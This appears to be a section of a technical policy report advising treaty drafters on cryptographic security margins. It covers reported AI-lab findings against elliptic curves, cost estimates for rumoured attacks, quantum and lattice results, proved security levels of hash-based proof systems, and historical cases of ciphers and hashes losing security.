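### The public papers of October and November 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Anthropic published a related result about six hours later. Other researchers quickly used these results to attack discrete logarithms.

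Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum published an algorithm for elliptic curves by the end of the month. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives its expected running time on a b-bit curve as

2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4)).

The new algorithm is faster than the square-root attack, which takes 2^(b/2) operations, when the key length b is large enough, but the O in its running time hides an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the new algorithm would need about 2^152 operations for a 256-bit curve, far more than the square-root attack's 2^128. It would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits.

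On 24 November, three researchers at Zhejiang University posted paper 2026/3020 on ePrint, the main archive for cryptography papers. Their algorithm is theoretically interesting because it makes no random choices. Social media posts soon announced that ECDSA was broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Satoru Kanno (菅野) worked through the steps for P-256 and found that one of them, a search through combinations, would alone take far more computation than Pollard's rho. Kanno saw no reason to change the 128-bit estimate, but did not rule out faster variants.

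These papers still matter because elliptic curves had no general algorithm of this kind before October and now have several. A drafter can no longer assume that the square-root attack is the best possible for large keys, although the published alternatives are useless at real key sizes.

### What officials and companies have confirmed

On 2 December, the NSA advised operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the main passages. The NSA tells operators to look for existing uses of methods outside CNSA 1.0 and 2.0, such as elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, EdDSA, old Diffie–Hellman groups and pairing-based cryptography. Where post-quantum signatures are not yet available, it accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a base, and 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems.

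The NSA attributed part of the urgency to recent discoveries by AI companies. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies judged that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

Krajčovič's *Čo vieme o oslabení eliptických kriviek* collects the official responses that followed on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid and confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse didn't answer when asked whether the attack needed a quantum computer. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards.

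On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in software, and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

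The next day, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 was insecure against ordinary computers. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw their funds, but considered the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe.

The published estimate of 2^103 operations doesn't explain this urgency. Even if each operation cost no more than a Bitcoin hash, the attack would cost over $2 trillion. The foundation may know of a cheaper attack, or it may have acted as a precaution. Tornado Cash is also a much better target than a single wallet, because anyone who recovered the secret behind its proof parameters could forge withdrawals from every pool.

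Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers the cryptography of Ethereum's validators comfortably safe. Validators, the computers that approve blocks, sign using the BLS12-381 curve. Buterin's judgement doesn't confirm an attack on that curve.

### What remains reported or inferred

The New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness involves elliptic curves. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays the newspaper's account that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, that OpenAI replicated it in November, and that an attack would not need a quantum computer. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, adds that one source thought the weakness affected only a weaker version of the standard, and that the Times could not determine its severity.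 "Weaker version" could mean shorter keys, pairing curves or something else.

Krajčovič reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged that there had been substantial progress in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers, and that well-resourced states might be able to use that progress. This is the statement that matters most for a treaty, but nobody had told Mozilla what the discovery was.

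int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who heard from "a reliable source" that someone had broken the P-256 curve. Schneier added that cryptographers call a method broken once it falls short of its promised security, even if an attack remains impractical.

Valsorda reads the NSA's advice as a sign that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than expected. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi was more cautious, since the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list a decade earlier. The NSA's treatment of RSA gives some support to Valsorda's reading. The agency still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems while telling operators to look for P-256, even though NIST rates that RSA key size as weaker than P-256. But this could also reflect the difficulty of replacing old RSA equipment.

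By 8 December, nobody had published the attack or publicly recovered a private key with it.

### Pricing the cube-root rumour

The most specific rumour is that a new algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem in about n^(1/3) operations instead of n^(1/2). EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026) attributes such an estimate to Eli Ben-Sasson, who helped invent hash-based proofs and now runs a company that sells them. Krajčovič links the idea to Alfred Menezes, who examined the NSA's curve choices in 2015. Cook's *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026) reports the same speculation, along with a claim that nothing has changed for RSA.

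An estimate of the rumoured attack's cost is useful to a drafter whether or not the rumour is true. If the attack takes about n^(1/3) operations, the security level is a third of the key length instead of half. The attack's cost depends on the cost of one curve operation, and no standard figure exists for custom chips. Adding two points on a 256-bit curve takes about six large multiplications if the attacker processes many additions together. Each multiplication combines about 65,000 pairs of bits. By a rough count of logic gates, one addition costs as much as ten Bitcoin hashes, or 2.3 × 10^-18 dollars. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

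| Curve | Level today | Level if the rumour is true | Cost per key if the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 bits | 112 bits | 75 bits | $70,000 |
| 256 bits | 128 bits | 85 bits | $110 million |
| 384 bits | 192 bits | 128 bits | About $10^21 |
| 521 bits | About 260 bits | 174 bits | More than $10^34 |

(The last two costs are if anything too low, because larger numbers take longer to multiply.)

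Cook used energy costs instead and put the cost of the 256-bit attack between $10 million and $1 billion, with $100 million as a middle figure. This supports the rough size of the earlier estimate, but both calculations assume that the rumoured algorithm exists and that each step is as simple as an ordinary curve operation.

A covert programme with $1 billion a year could then break about nine 256-bit keys a year. It would probably start with the treaty's firmware key or the parameters of a pairing-based proof system, because one success would undermine a million chips or every later proof. Chip keys are less attractive because breaking 49,000 of them separately would cost over $5 trillion. If the new attack shared work between keys as efficiently as Pollard's rho does, the total would be about $25 billion, still more than a national codebreaking budget.

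If the treaty's million AI chips were all H100s, and each curve operation took as much computation as ten hashes, the chips would take about 1,500 years to break one 256-bit key.

Several unknowns could make the attack much harder:

- **Constants.** If each step took 1,000 times as much computation as a curve operation, the 256-bit attack would cost $110 billion.
- **Memory.** If the attack had to store a 32-byte value for each of its 2^85 steps, it would need about 10^27 bytes, far more than all the world's storage.
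- **Preparation.** Bernstein and Lange's table attack on P-256 already reaches the cube root, but only after 2^170 operations of preparation. A new attack would be important only if it avoided most of that work.
- **Inputs.** int08h asks whether the attacker needs only the public key or also a large pile of signatures from one device. Each chip in the treaty signs about 37 snapshots a year, so yearly key changes might block an attack that needs thousands of signatures.

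Cook also mentions speculation that the NSA has known of the attack for a decade. The cube-root rule would explain why CNSA 1.0 combined 384-bit curves with 3,072-bit RSA, because both would then have 128 bits of security. This match is only weak evidence, since the same suite also required AES-256.

If the rumour is true for curves in general, switching to another country's 256-bit curve would not help. P-256 and China's SM2 would both fall to 85 bits, as would BLS12-381 despite its larger field. P-384 would still have 128 bits, which makes it the better choice wherever a treaty needs a conventional curve in a hybrid.

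### Quantum computers

The quantum threat to RSA and elliptic curves comes from Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, which solves both factoring and discrete logarithms. The computing resources it needs grow so slowly with key length that moving from P-256 to P-384 would delay a successful attack only briefly.

Researchers use logical qubits, which are reliable enough for long calculations, to measure how large a quantum computer an attack would need. Each logical qubit consists of many error-prone physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 modulus in under a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million.

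Estimates of the qubits needed to break 256-bit curves have also fallen. A 2017 design needed 2,330 logical qubits. Google researchers reduced this to below 1,200 in March 2026, and estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. A later design by Luo and colleagues uses 835 logical qubits and about 1.7 billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive basic operation in such a calculation. The 835 qubits are for the circuit that adds two points on the curve, and the complete attack may need a few more.

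These figures are for secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, but P-256 has the same key length and should take about the same resources to break. A 256-bit curve therefore now looks easier to break with a quantum computer than RSA-2048, although NIST rates the curve 16 bits stronger against classical attacks. No quantum computer capable of either attack exists yet. But better algorithms alone have reduced the number of qubits needed, so a forecast based only on hardware progress would overestimate how long the defender has.

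For records that must stay secret until 2076, a drafter should assume that someone will eventually build the machine.

### Lattices and the papers of 30 November

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on a different problem. In its simplest form, the public key contains a table of numbers A and a list

b = As + e,

where s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, finding s would be school algebra. With them, the best known methods search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To keep keys small, both standards generate A from a few polynomials, which gives the lattice extra structure that an attacker might exploit.

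Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, with computer-checked proofs. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice methods.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, saw the results before publication and called the attack "galactic", meaning better in theory but requiring far too much computation to run. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, so the paper does not lower the current security level of either standard. The panel found no improvement for ordinary computers, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure.

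The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but considers it an open question whether it could ever become practical. Valsorda found the result reassuring because it suggests that the AI companies have examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA closely and found nothing worse. This is modest evidence, since the companies have shown that they withhold some discoveries.

The panel recommends the highest security level a system supports, together with a second method that relies on different mathematics. On the web, ML-KEM is usually paired with X25519, a 256-bit curve. If a lattice attack appeared and the cube-root rumour were true, each recorded session would cost about $110 million to read today and perhaps $1 million by 2046. P-384 would offer better protection than X25519 against ordinary computers, but it would not help against a quantum computer.

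For the treaty's long-lived secrets, the parties could add FrodoKEM, a method that uses lattices without the extra structure. It needs around 16 kilobytes per exchange at a medium security level, or about three gigabytes for all 200,000 filings. It would still fail if someone broke lattice cryptography in general, so the parties would still need P-384 alongside it.

A simpler solution for the firmware key is to use SLH-DSA signatures, which rely only on a hash function, so better attacks on elliptic curves, factoring or lattices would not affect them. At the highest security level, each signature takes 30 to 50 kilobytes, which would be awkward for millions of chip logs but is insignificant for a firmware update.

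## Check whether a proof system's stated bits are proved

Proofs built only from hash functions avoid the public-key problems, so they are a natural choice for treaty filings. But many of these systems are advertised with security levels that nobody has proved, and in November 2025 mathematicians disproved some of the assumptions behind those levels. A drafter who is offered "100 bits" needs to know how the designers calculated that figure.

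### From a computation to a codeword

Most hash-based proofs are of a type known as STARKs, and most STARKs use FRI, a method of checking a long list of numbers by looking at a few of them. The prover proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It records the computation in a table with one row per step. Fixed equations link each row to the next.
2. It finds, for each column, the polynomial of degree less than k that passes through the column's k values. It then evaluates that polynomial at n points, where n is several times k. The resulting list is a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, the kind of error-correcting code that lets a scratched CD play.
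3. It commits to the lists with a Merkle tree.
4. It uses random numbers to combine the columns and equations into a single list. If the computation broke any equation, this list is almost certainly far from every codeword.
5. It folds the list by splitting it into two halves, multiplying one by a random number and adding it to the other. It repeats this until the list is short enough to send in full.
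6. It opens the committed lists at q random positions (the queries), and the verifier checks the folding there.

In a non-interactive proof, the random numbers and positions all come from hashes.

The code rate ρ is k/n. Two different polynomials of degree less than k agree at fewer than k points, so two different codewords differ in more than a 1 − ρ share of their positions. At a rate of 1/4, changing one table entry changes over three quarters of the codeword. If the prover committed to the table itself, a single false entry would occupy one position among millions, and a few random checks would almost certainly miss it.

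### What each query is worth

A cheater may commit to a list that isn't a codeword at all. Suppose it differs from the nearest codeword in a share θ of its positions. A random query misses all the differences with probability 1 − θ, and the cheater passes only if every query misses. In bits, the queries are worth

q × log₂(1 / (1 − θ)).

The verifier can rely on a given θ only if combining and folding preserve the distance. An unlucky random number might turn two lists that are far from the code into one that is close to it. Theorems about "proximity gaps" limit how often this happens. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which, if f + z × g is close to the code for enough values of the random number z, then the lists f and g must both be close to it, at largely the same positions.

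The security each query adds therefore depends on how large θ can be before the theorem stops applying. Ethereum's *soundcalc*, a public calculator for these systems, uses two proved limits. Within the unique-decoding limit, (1 − ρ)/2, a list has at most one nearby codeword. Within the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ, it can have several, but only a limited number. Many designers went further and assumed that θ could approach 1 − ρ, which coding theorists call capacity.

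For a proof with rate 1/4 and 50 queries, the three analyses give:

| Analysis | Largest θ | Bits per query | 50 queries | With 20 bits of grinding | Queries for 100 bits, with that grinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding (proved) | 0.375 | 0.68 | 34 bits | 54 bits | 118 |
| Johnson bound (proved) | 0.5 | 1 | 50 bits | 70 bits | 80 |
| Capacity (assumed) | 0.75 | 2 | 100 bits | 120 bits | 40 |

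The proof file is identical in all three rows. At the hashing prices used earlier, 2^100 attempts would cost $290 billion, and 2^50 would cost a small fraction of a cent.

The difference can be large. In Pico, a system that proves that ordinary programs ran correctly, one component uses 84 queries at rate 1/2 with 16 bits of grinding. This gives 100 bits under the capacity assumption, while the figure from Ethereum's calculator is 53 bits.

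### Field size and grinding

Extra queries stop helping once another part of the proof is the weakest. The random numbers used for combining and folding come from a field F. If *a* of its |F| elements would let a false list through, the cheater succeeds in that round with probability *a*/|F|.

In the unique-decoding analysis, a is about n, the number of positions in the codeword. Many systems work with 31-bit numbers and draw their challenges from an extension field of about 2^124 elements. With a codeword of 2^24 positions, this limits the proof to 100 bits of security, however many queries it uses.

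In the Johnson analysis, a grows quickly as θ approaches the bound. Ben-Sasson and colleagues reduced a from about n²/η⁷ to about n/η⁵, where η is the distance between θ and the bound. For the same codeword and field with η = 1/32, and ignoring constants, their result raises the limit from 41 bits to 75. Keeping θ that far below the bound also means that 50 queries at rate 1/4 provide about 46 bits instead of 50.

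Grinding can strengthen either part. Before the prover receives its next random values, it must find a number whose hash with the proof so far begins with g zero bits. This takes about 2^g hashes per attempt, so the round gains g bits of security.

The level of the whole proof is then approximately the smaller of two figures,

q × log₂(1 / (1 − θ)) + g₁ and log₂(|F| / a) + g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are the grinding attached to the queries and to the earlier rounds.

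An audit finding on the platform Cantina applies this arithmetic to OpenVM, another system for proving ordinary programs. At rate 1/16, each query gives 0.9125 bits under unique decoding, so 88 queries give 80.3 bits, and 20 bits of grinding raise that to 100.3. In the rounds that combine up to 2,000 columns, the size of the table subtracts 36 bits from the field's roughly 123.5, leaving 87.5, and 12 bits of grinding raise that to 99.5. The system's proved level is the lower of the two totals, 99.5 bits.

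According to its documentation, *soundcalc* rates each round separately and reports the lowest result. Against attackers with ordinary computers, that result is also roughly the security level of the non-interactive proof. The relationship is different for quantum attackers, and the tool does not yet calculate it.

### The conjectures that fell in November 2025

The capacity assumption came from a conjecture that proximity gaps hold almost up to 1 − ρ, with a number of unlucky values that grows only as a fixed power of n. The Ethereum Foundation had offered a million-dollar prize for settling such questions, and several groups published answers within days of each other.

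*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three conjectures that extended up to capacity. The first was the original conjecture about combined lists. The second was a stronger version used for WHIR, a newer alternative to FRI. The third, used by the FRI variant DEEP-FRI, concerned how many codewords can lie near one list.

Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen refuted the original conjecture with explicit counterexamples. According to *Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, a summary of that month's papers, the codes in these counterexamples have rates that shrink towards zero, whereas real systems use fixed rates. Ben-Sasson and colleagues then refuted a weaker form of the conjecture. For any fixed power of n, they found codes with more unlucky values than that power, even at a constant distance below capacity. For some codes of rate 1/16, the number of unlucky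 values jumps from about n to nearly n² at the Johnson bound.

Their main counterexamples use fields built on binary arithmetic, whereas many deployed systems use prime fields. That difference offered some reassurance until April 2026, when *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for prime fields. In that counterexample, the number of unlucky values grows exponentially in 1/η, where η is the distance to capacity.

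Both proved limits still hold, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues improved the bounds within them. Proofs up to capacity also exist for some other codes. Goyal and Guruswami's *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (2025) gives them for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) covers codes that group several values into each position. Existing provers can't simply switch to random points, because they need regularly arranged points to compute codewords quickly.

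For standard codes beyond the Johnson bound, only unproved assumptions remain. Crites and Stewart proposed replacements that stop slightly short of capacity, at the "list-decoding capacity". For a large field this is the θ that solves

θ + H(θ) / log₂|F| = 1 − ρ,

where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ). With rate 1/4 and a 124-bit field, θ falls from 0.75 to about 0.743, and 50 queries are worth 98 bits instead of 100. The replacement conjecture thus barely changes the number, but it is still a conjecture. Proving anything beyond the Johnson bound will be hard, since Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that it would also require progress on how many codewords can lie near one list, a much older open problem.

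### Missing proofs and known attacks

None of these papers shows how to forge proofs in deployed systems with little computation. They show that a general statement about codes is false, which removes the justification for some advertised security levels. Diamond and Gruen estimate that, at rate 1/2, reaching 100 bits takes about 103 queries, only slightly more than the 100 that the conjecture predicted.

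Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe attacks near the list-decoding limit on STARKs for very simple problems. In July 2026, Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi updated *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (2026) with revised estimates of how much computation attacks take. Ethereum's calculator also gives a separate figure based on the best known attack.

The example with rate 1/4 and 50 queries still has close to 100 bits of security against the best known attack. Its proved level is 50 bits before the field limit. The true difficulty of forging a proof lies somewhere between the two, and a new attack could lower the first figure towards the second.

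That uncertainty may be acceptable where attackers would probably need to learn of a breakthrough from published research. But a state that wants to cheat on a treaty can employ its own mathematicians and keep their findings secret. The verifier cannot tell whether the state has an attack whose difficulty falls between the two figures. The proved level is therefore the safer number to use in a treaty, with the best-known-attack figure stated beside it.

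Published comparisons do not always separate proved bits from unproved ones. A table in Starknet's documentation has a single column for security bits, which lists the proof systems RISC Zero at 96 and OpenVM and SP1 at 100 each.

### How Ethereum set its target

Ethereum is the best-documented case of a large community choosing a security level for such proofs. The community wants the computers that validate its blockchain to check a short proof of each block instead of repeating every transaction. If those computers accepted a false proof, someone could create money from nothing.

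*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) set out the first requirements in July 2025. Proof systems should aim for 128 bits, but 100 bits would be acceptable for the first months of use. Proofs had to be under 300 KiB, and proving a typical block had to take at most ten seconds on equipment costing no more than $100,000. Gold expected the rules on unproved conjectures to tighten later.

By December 2025 the developers had largely solved the speed problem. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote that mathematicians had disproved foundational conjectures and that a system advertised at 100 bits might really have 80. From then on, only proved bits would count. The foundation set three milestones:

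| Deadline | Proved security | Largest final proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | – | – | Enter all circuits in the common calculator |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Describe how the proofs fit together |
| End of 2026, later early December | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Argue formally that the combination is sound |

The size limits matter because more security usually means a larger proof, and every block's proof has to cross the network in seconds. The common calculator also matters because it prevents each team from choosing the assumption that makes its own system look most secure.

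Results from around April 2026, when OpenVM 2.0 was in beta, show how far apart the teams were:

| System | Proved bits | Final proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pico | 53 | 281 KiB |
| Airbender | 64 | 1,951 KiB |
| SP1 | 98 | 1,001 KiB |
| OpenVM 1.5 | 100 | 8,231 KiB |
| OpenVM 2.0 beta | 100 | 140 KiB |
| ZisK | 128 | 313 KiB |

ZisK and OpenVM 2.0 met the numerical targets for May. ZisK also had the security required for December, but its proof was 13 KiB too large. In July, *Releasing OpenVM 2.0 to Production* (Sun, 2026) reported 100 proved bits of security and proofs under 300 kB for the finished version of OpenVM 2.0. That version took an average of 5.4 seconds per block on eight graphics processors. Neither system's result meets the December target.

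The two OpenVM rows have the same proved level, but the newer proof is almost 60 times smaller. Its first-stage proofs are still about 24 MB each. The prover then proves that it has checked them, and repeats this step on the resulting proofs until one small proof is left. This technique, called recursion, adds more places where mistakes can occur.

In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) asked each team for a paper on its whole architecture, because designers often don't document how the components fit together. The system's security depends on those connections, even if every component is sound.

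In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced better.codes, a public competition to prove more bits without changing the system. The competition fixes the parameters of one Reed–Solomon problem and invites people to work on it with AI agents. Each entry must prove a higher security bound in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The target is 128 bits. Rival states could use the same approach, since each can run the checker on its own computers without trusting the other side's mathematicians.

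### Fiat–Shamir attacks that no bit count prevents

All these figures assume that the hash function behaves like a source of fresh random numbers. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents an attack that breaks this assumption for a widely used design, whichever hash function its designers choose.

The attack targets GKR, a method that uses sumcheck to verify a computation layer by layer. The prover commits to its private data and claims an output. The verifier encodes that output as a polynomial, picks a random point r and checks the claim there. In the non-interactive version, r is a hash of the program, the commitment and the claimed output.

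A cheater can write a program that calculates this hash itself and so obtains the point r that the verifier will check. The program then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but matches it at r, so the check passes even though the claim is false. A bigger field or more grinding would not help, because the cheater doesn't search for a lucky hash.

The researchers then showed that a cheater can alter almost any program in this way. The altered program computes the same results as the original but contains a back door for proving one chosen false output. Testing the program's behaviour would not reveal the back door.

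The attack works only if the proof system accepts computations deep enough to include the hash function and the commitment. In the attack's practical form, the cheater must also know both before writing the program. Polyhedra, whose Expander system used the design, added countermeasures after the researchers warned it. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the circumstances "highly contrived" and did not expect practical attacks.

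A treaty comes closer to those circumstances than most uses do, because the inspected state might supply the program that describes its own training run and would have years to prepare. The two sides should agree on the program's exact text before anyone chooses the random values for the proofs. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) used a suitably strict standard, which requires the proof system to remain sound even if an adversary designed the computation. OpenVM 2.0 uses GKR, but for a fixed task of matching values between tables. Khovratovich and colleagues thought their attack did not apply to such simple, standard computations.

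A more ordinary mistake is to leave the statement being proved out of the hash. A cheater can then fix the challenges first and adjust the claim to suit them. Khovratovich and colleagues note that some implementations have contained this mistake, and that it has led to actual attacks.

### Proof-friendly hashes

Recursion requires the prover to prove that it calculated many hashes correctly. SHA-256 takes a lot of computation to prove because it shuffles individual bits, whereas the proof works with large numbers. Designers therefore built hash functions from additions and multiplications in the proof's field. The best known is Poseidon, and OpenVM 2.0 uses its successor, Poseidon2.

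Poseidon's simple algebra reduces the computation needed to prove a hash, but it also gives attackers equations to solve. Poseidon dates from 2019, so cryptanalysts have had far less time to study it than SHA-256, which is from 2001. The Ethereum Foundation has paid bounties for attacks on versions with fewer rounds of mixing. Those attacks don't break the full function, but they show that its security margin is still under investigation.

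The calculator excludes the hash function. Systems with 31-bit numbers often use eight of them as a hash. This hash is 248 bits long, so it gives at most 124 bits of security against collisions. Such a system cannot reach 128 bits of security overall, even if every other part does.

To prove something about a filed training record, the prover has to recompute the record's hash inside the proof. If the state files both a SHA-384 hash and a Poseidon hash as commitments to the record, but the proof uses only the Poseidon hash, the state could use a Poseidon collision to prove a claim about the wrong record. Inspectors would discover the substitution only if they later opened the record and checked both hashes. For the most important filings, proving the SHA-384 hash may be worth the extra computation.

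### Errors in the circuits

A proof can also be sound but prove the wrong thing if the equations that describe the computation (the circuit) allow a step that the program does not. For instance, OpenVM's tables exchange values, and the proof checks that the counts of values sent and received cancel out. But the counts wrap around to zero at about two billion, so that many false entries would be counted as zero. zkSecurity explains that the total number of exchanges must stay below that limit.

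Mistakes of this kind are common enough to plan for. Veridise's *Proving the Absence of Soundness Bugs in ZKsync Airbender* (2026) reports three critical flaws in Airbender, all since fixed. Veridise's software could verify 21 of Airbender's 26 circuits.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that the circuit matches its specification, can still miss errors. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) examined a version of SP1 with verified circuits for 62 machine instructions. Standard tests found that the circuit for one jump instruction failed to clear the last bit of its target address. The verified theorem assumed that the target was a multiple of four, so it did not cover the faulty case.

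That bug made some valid programs impossible to prove, but it would not have let anyone prove a falsehood. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes seven more bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM that either had the same effect or made the system run programs incorrectly. Under a treaty, a bug that blocks valid proofs could leave an honest state unable to show that it complied.

### Proofs of AI training and inference

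Many published proof systems for AI computations rely on elliptic curves, so the proved limits for Reed–Solomon codes do not apply to them. EZKL, a popular tool for proving a neural network's output, normally uses a pairing-based method on the BN254 curve. zkLLM, a system for large language models, uses BLS12-381, which is usually rated at 128 bits. The security levels of both systems depend on the curve problems whose hardness came into doubt in December 2026. Polyhedra's zkPyTorch runs on Expander, the system that Khovratovich and colleagues warned about.

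General-purpose systems may take over some of this work. Sun suggests proving a model's calculations in a specially designed circuit, then verifying that proof inside an OpenVM proof that also covers the ordinary code around the model. The combination would be no stronger than the circuit's proof, so a drafter would need a proved security level for both proofs.

OpenVM can wrap its proof in a smaller one for use on a blockchain, but the wrapper relies on a pairing curve and needs a trusted setup. Gold's rules for Ethereum excluded wrappers that need such a setup. A treaty should likewise require the unwrapped proof.

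### What more proved bits would cost a treaty

Ethereum's developers have struggled to reach 128 proved bits because they have ten seconds to prove a block and must send each proof to computers around the world. A treaty doesn't have these limits. The states in the invented treaty would file 10,000 proofs a year and have at least a week for each.

Adding queries is the simplest way to use that freedom. The prover has already computed the codewords and Merkle trees, so it only has to open more positions. With a codeword of 2^24 positions and 2,000 columns, each query adds about 18 kB to a simple proof. (Lowering the rate from 1/4 to 1/16 would make the prover compute and hash four times as many values, but would raise the unique-decoding value of a query only from 0.68 to 0.91 bits. It can never exceed 1.)

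The prover could also do more grinding, since 40 bits would take an H100 about two minutes per round at its estimated Bitcoin hashing speed. With that much grinding, 130 queries at rate 1/4 would give 128 bits in the unique-decoding analysis. The same amount in the combining rounds would raise the security of a 124-bit field to about 129 bits.

Such a proof would take up roughly 2.3 MB, eight times Ethereum's limit. All 200,000 filings would fit in half a terabyte.

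## Leave a margin for attacks nobody has published

Even a proof with 128 bits of proven security relies on a hash function whose strength nobody has proved. The security levels of that hash function and of every cipher and key in the treaty are based on the best published attacks, and a state with good codebreakers may have better ones. Past cases are the only evidence of how much better they could be.

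### How many bits methods have lost

| Method | Claimed level | Later level | Who knew before the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES cipher (1977) | 56 bits | 47 bits (1992), 43 bits (1993), given that many encrypted messages | IBM and the NSA knew the first technique by 1974 |
| MD5 hash (1992) | 64 bits | 39 bits or fewer (2009) | Flame's makers had their own version of a known attack by 2010 |
| SHA-0 hash (1993) | 80 bits | 61 bits (1998), 39 bits (2005) | The NSA knew of a flaw by 1995 |
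| SHA-1 hash (1995) | 80 bits | 69 bits (2005), 63 bits (2017), 61 bits (2020) | No known case |
| BN254 curve | 128 bits | About 103 bits (2016) | No known case |
| SIKE key establishment (2017) | 128 bits | One hour on one processor core (2022) | No known case |

The longest known head start over published research involves differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looks for output differences that occur more often than chance would produce. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990 and later used it to attack DES with 2^47 chosen messages. DES resisted surprisingly well, given that the same technique broke FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher with a longer key, with about 2,000 messages.

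Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in 1994 that IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request, because the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if the technique were published. For 16 years, designers elsewhere could build a cipher like FEAL without knowing that it was vulnerable to this attack. But IBM's designers don't seem to have prepared for linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993 and needs only 2^43 messages to break DES.

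The NSA also designed SHA-0, and two years later corrected it by adding a one-bit rotation, which produced SHA-1. The agency did not describe the flaw, and it took until 1998 for Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux to publish an attack that worked on SHA-0 but not on SHA-1.

A state exploited a publicly known weakness in MD5. Xiaoyun Wang's team published the first collisions in 2004. In 2008, researchers including Marc Stevens and Alexander Sotirov used about 200 PlayStation consoles to forge a certificate that let them impersonate any secure website. One of Microsoft's licensing services still signed with MD5 after that. In 2012, investigators found that Flame, a spying program active mainly in Iran and nearby countries, carried a forged Microsoft signature that let it pass as a Windows update. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame.

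Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used a collision method different from the published ones. Fillinger and Stevens later estimated that the method needed at least about 2^46 hash computations, which was a small amount of computing even then. The forgers also had to predict the certificate's serial number, which depended on the millisecond when Microsoft's server issued it. The weekly random value in the invented treaty would block this kind of attack more reliably because nobody can predict it.

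Published attacks weakened SHA-1 slowly. Wang, Yin and Yu described a 2^69 attack in 2005, but nobody produced an actual collision until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found one with about 2^63 computations on processors that cost roughly $110,000 to rent. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a collision between two documents whose beginnings they could choose separately, which is what a cheating state would want. They paid about $75,000 and estimated that a simple collision would cost $11,000. By then, a simple collision took half a million times less work than SHA-1's designers had promised.

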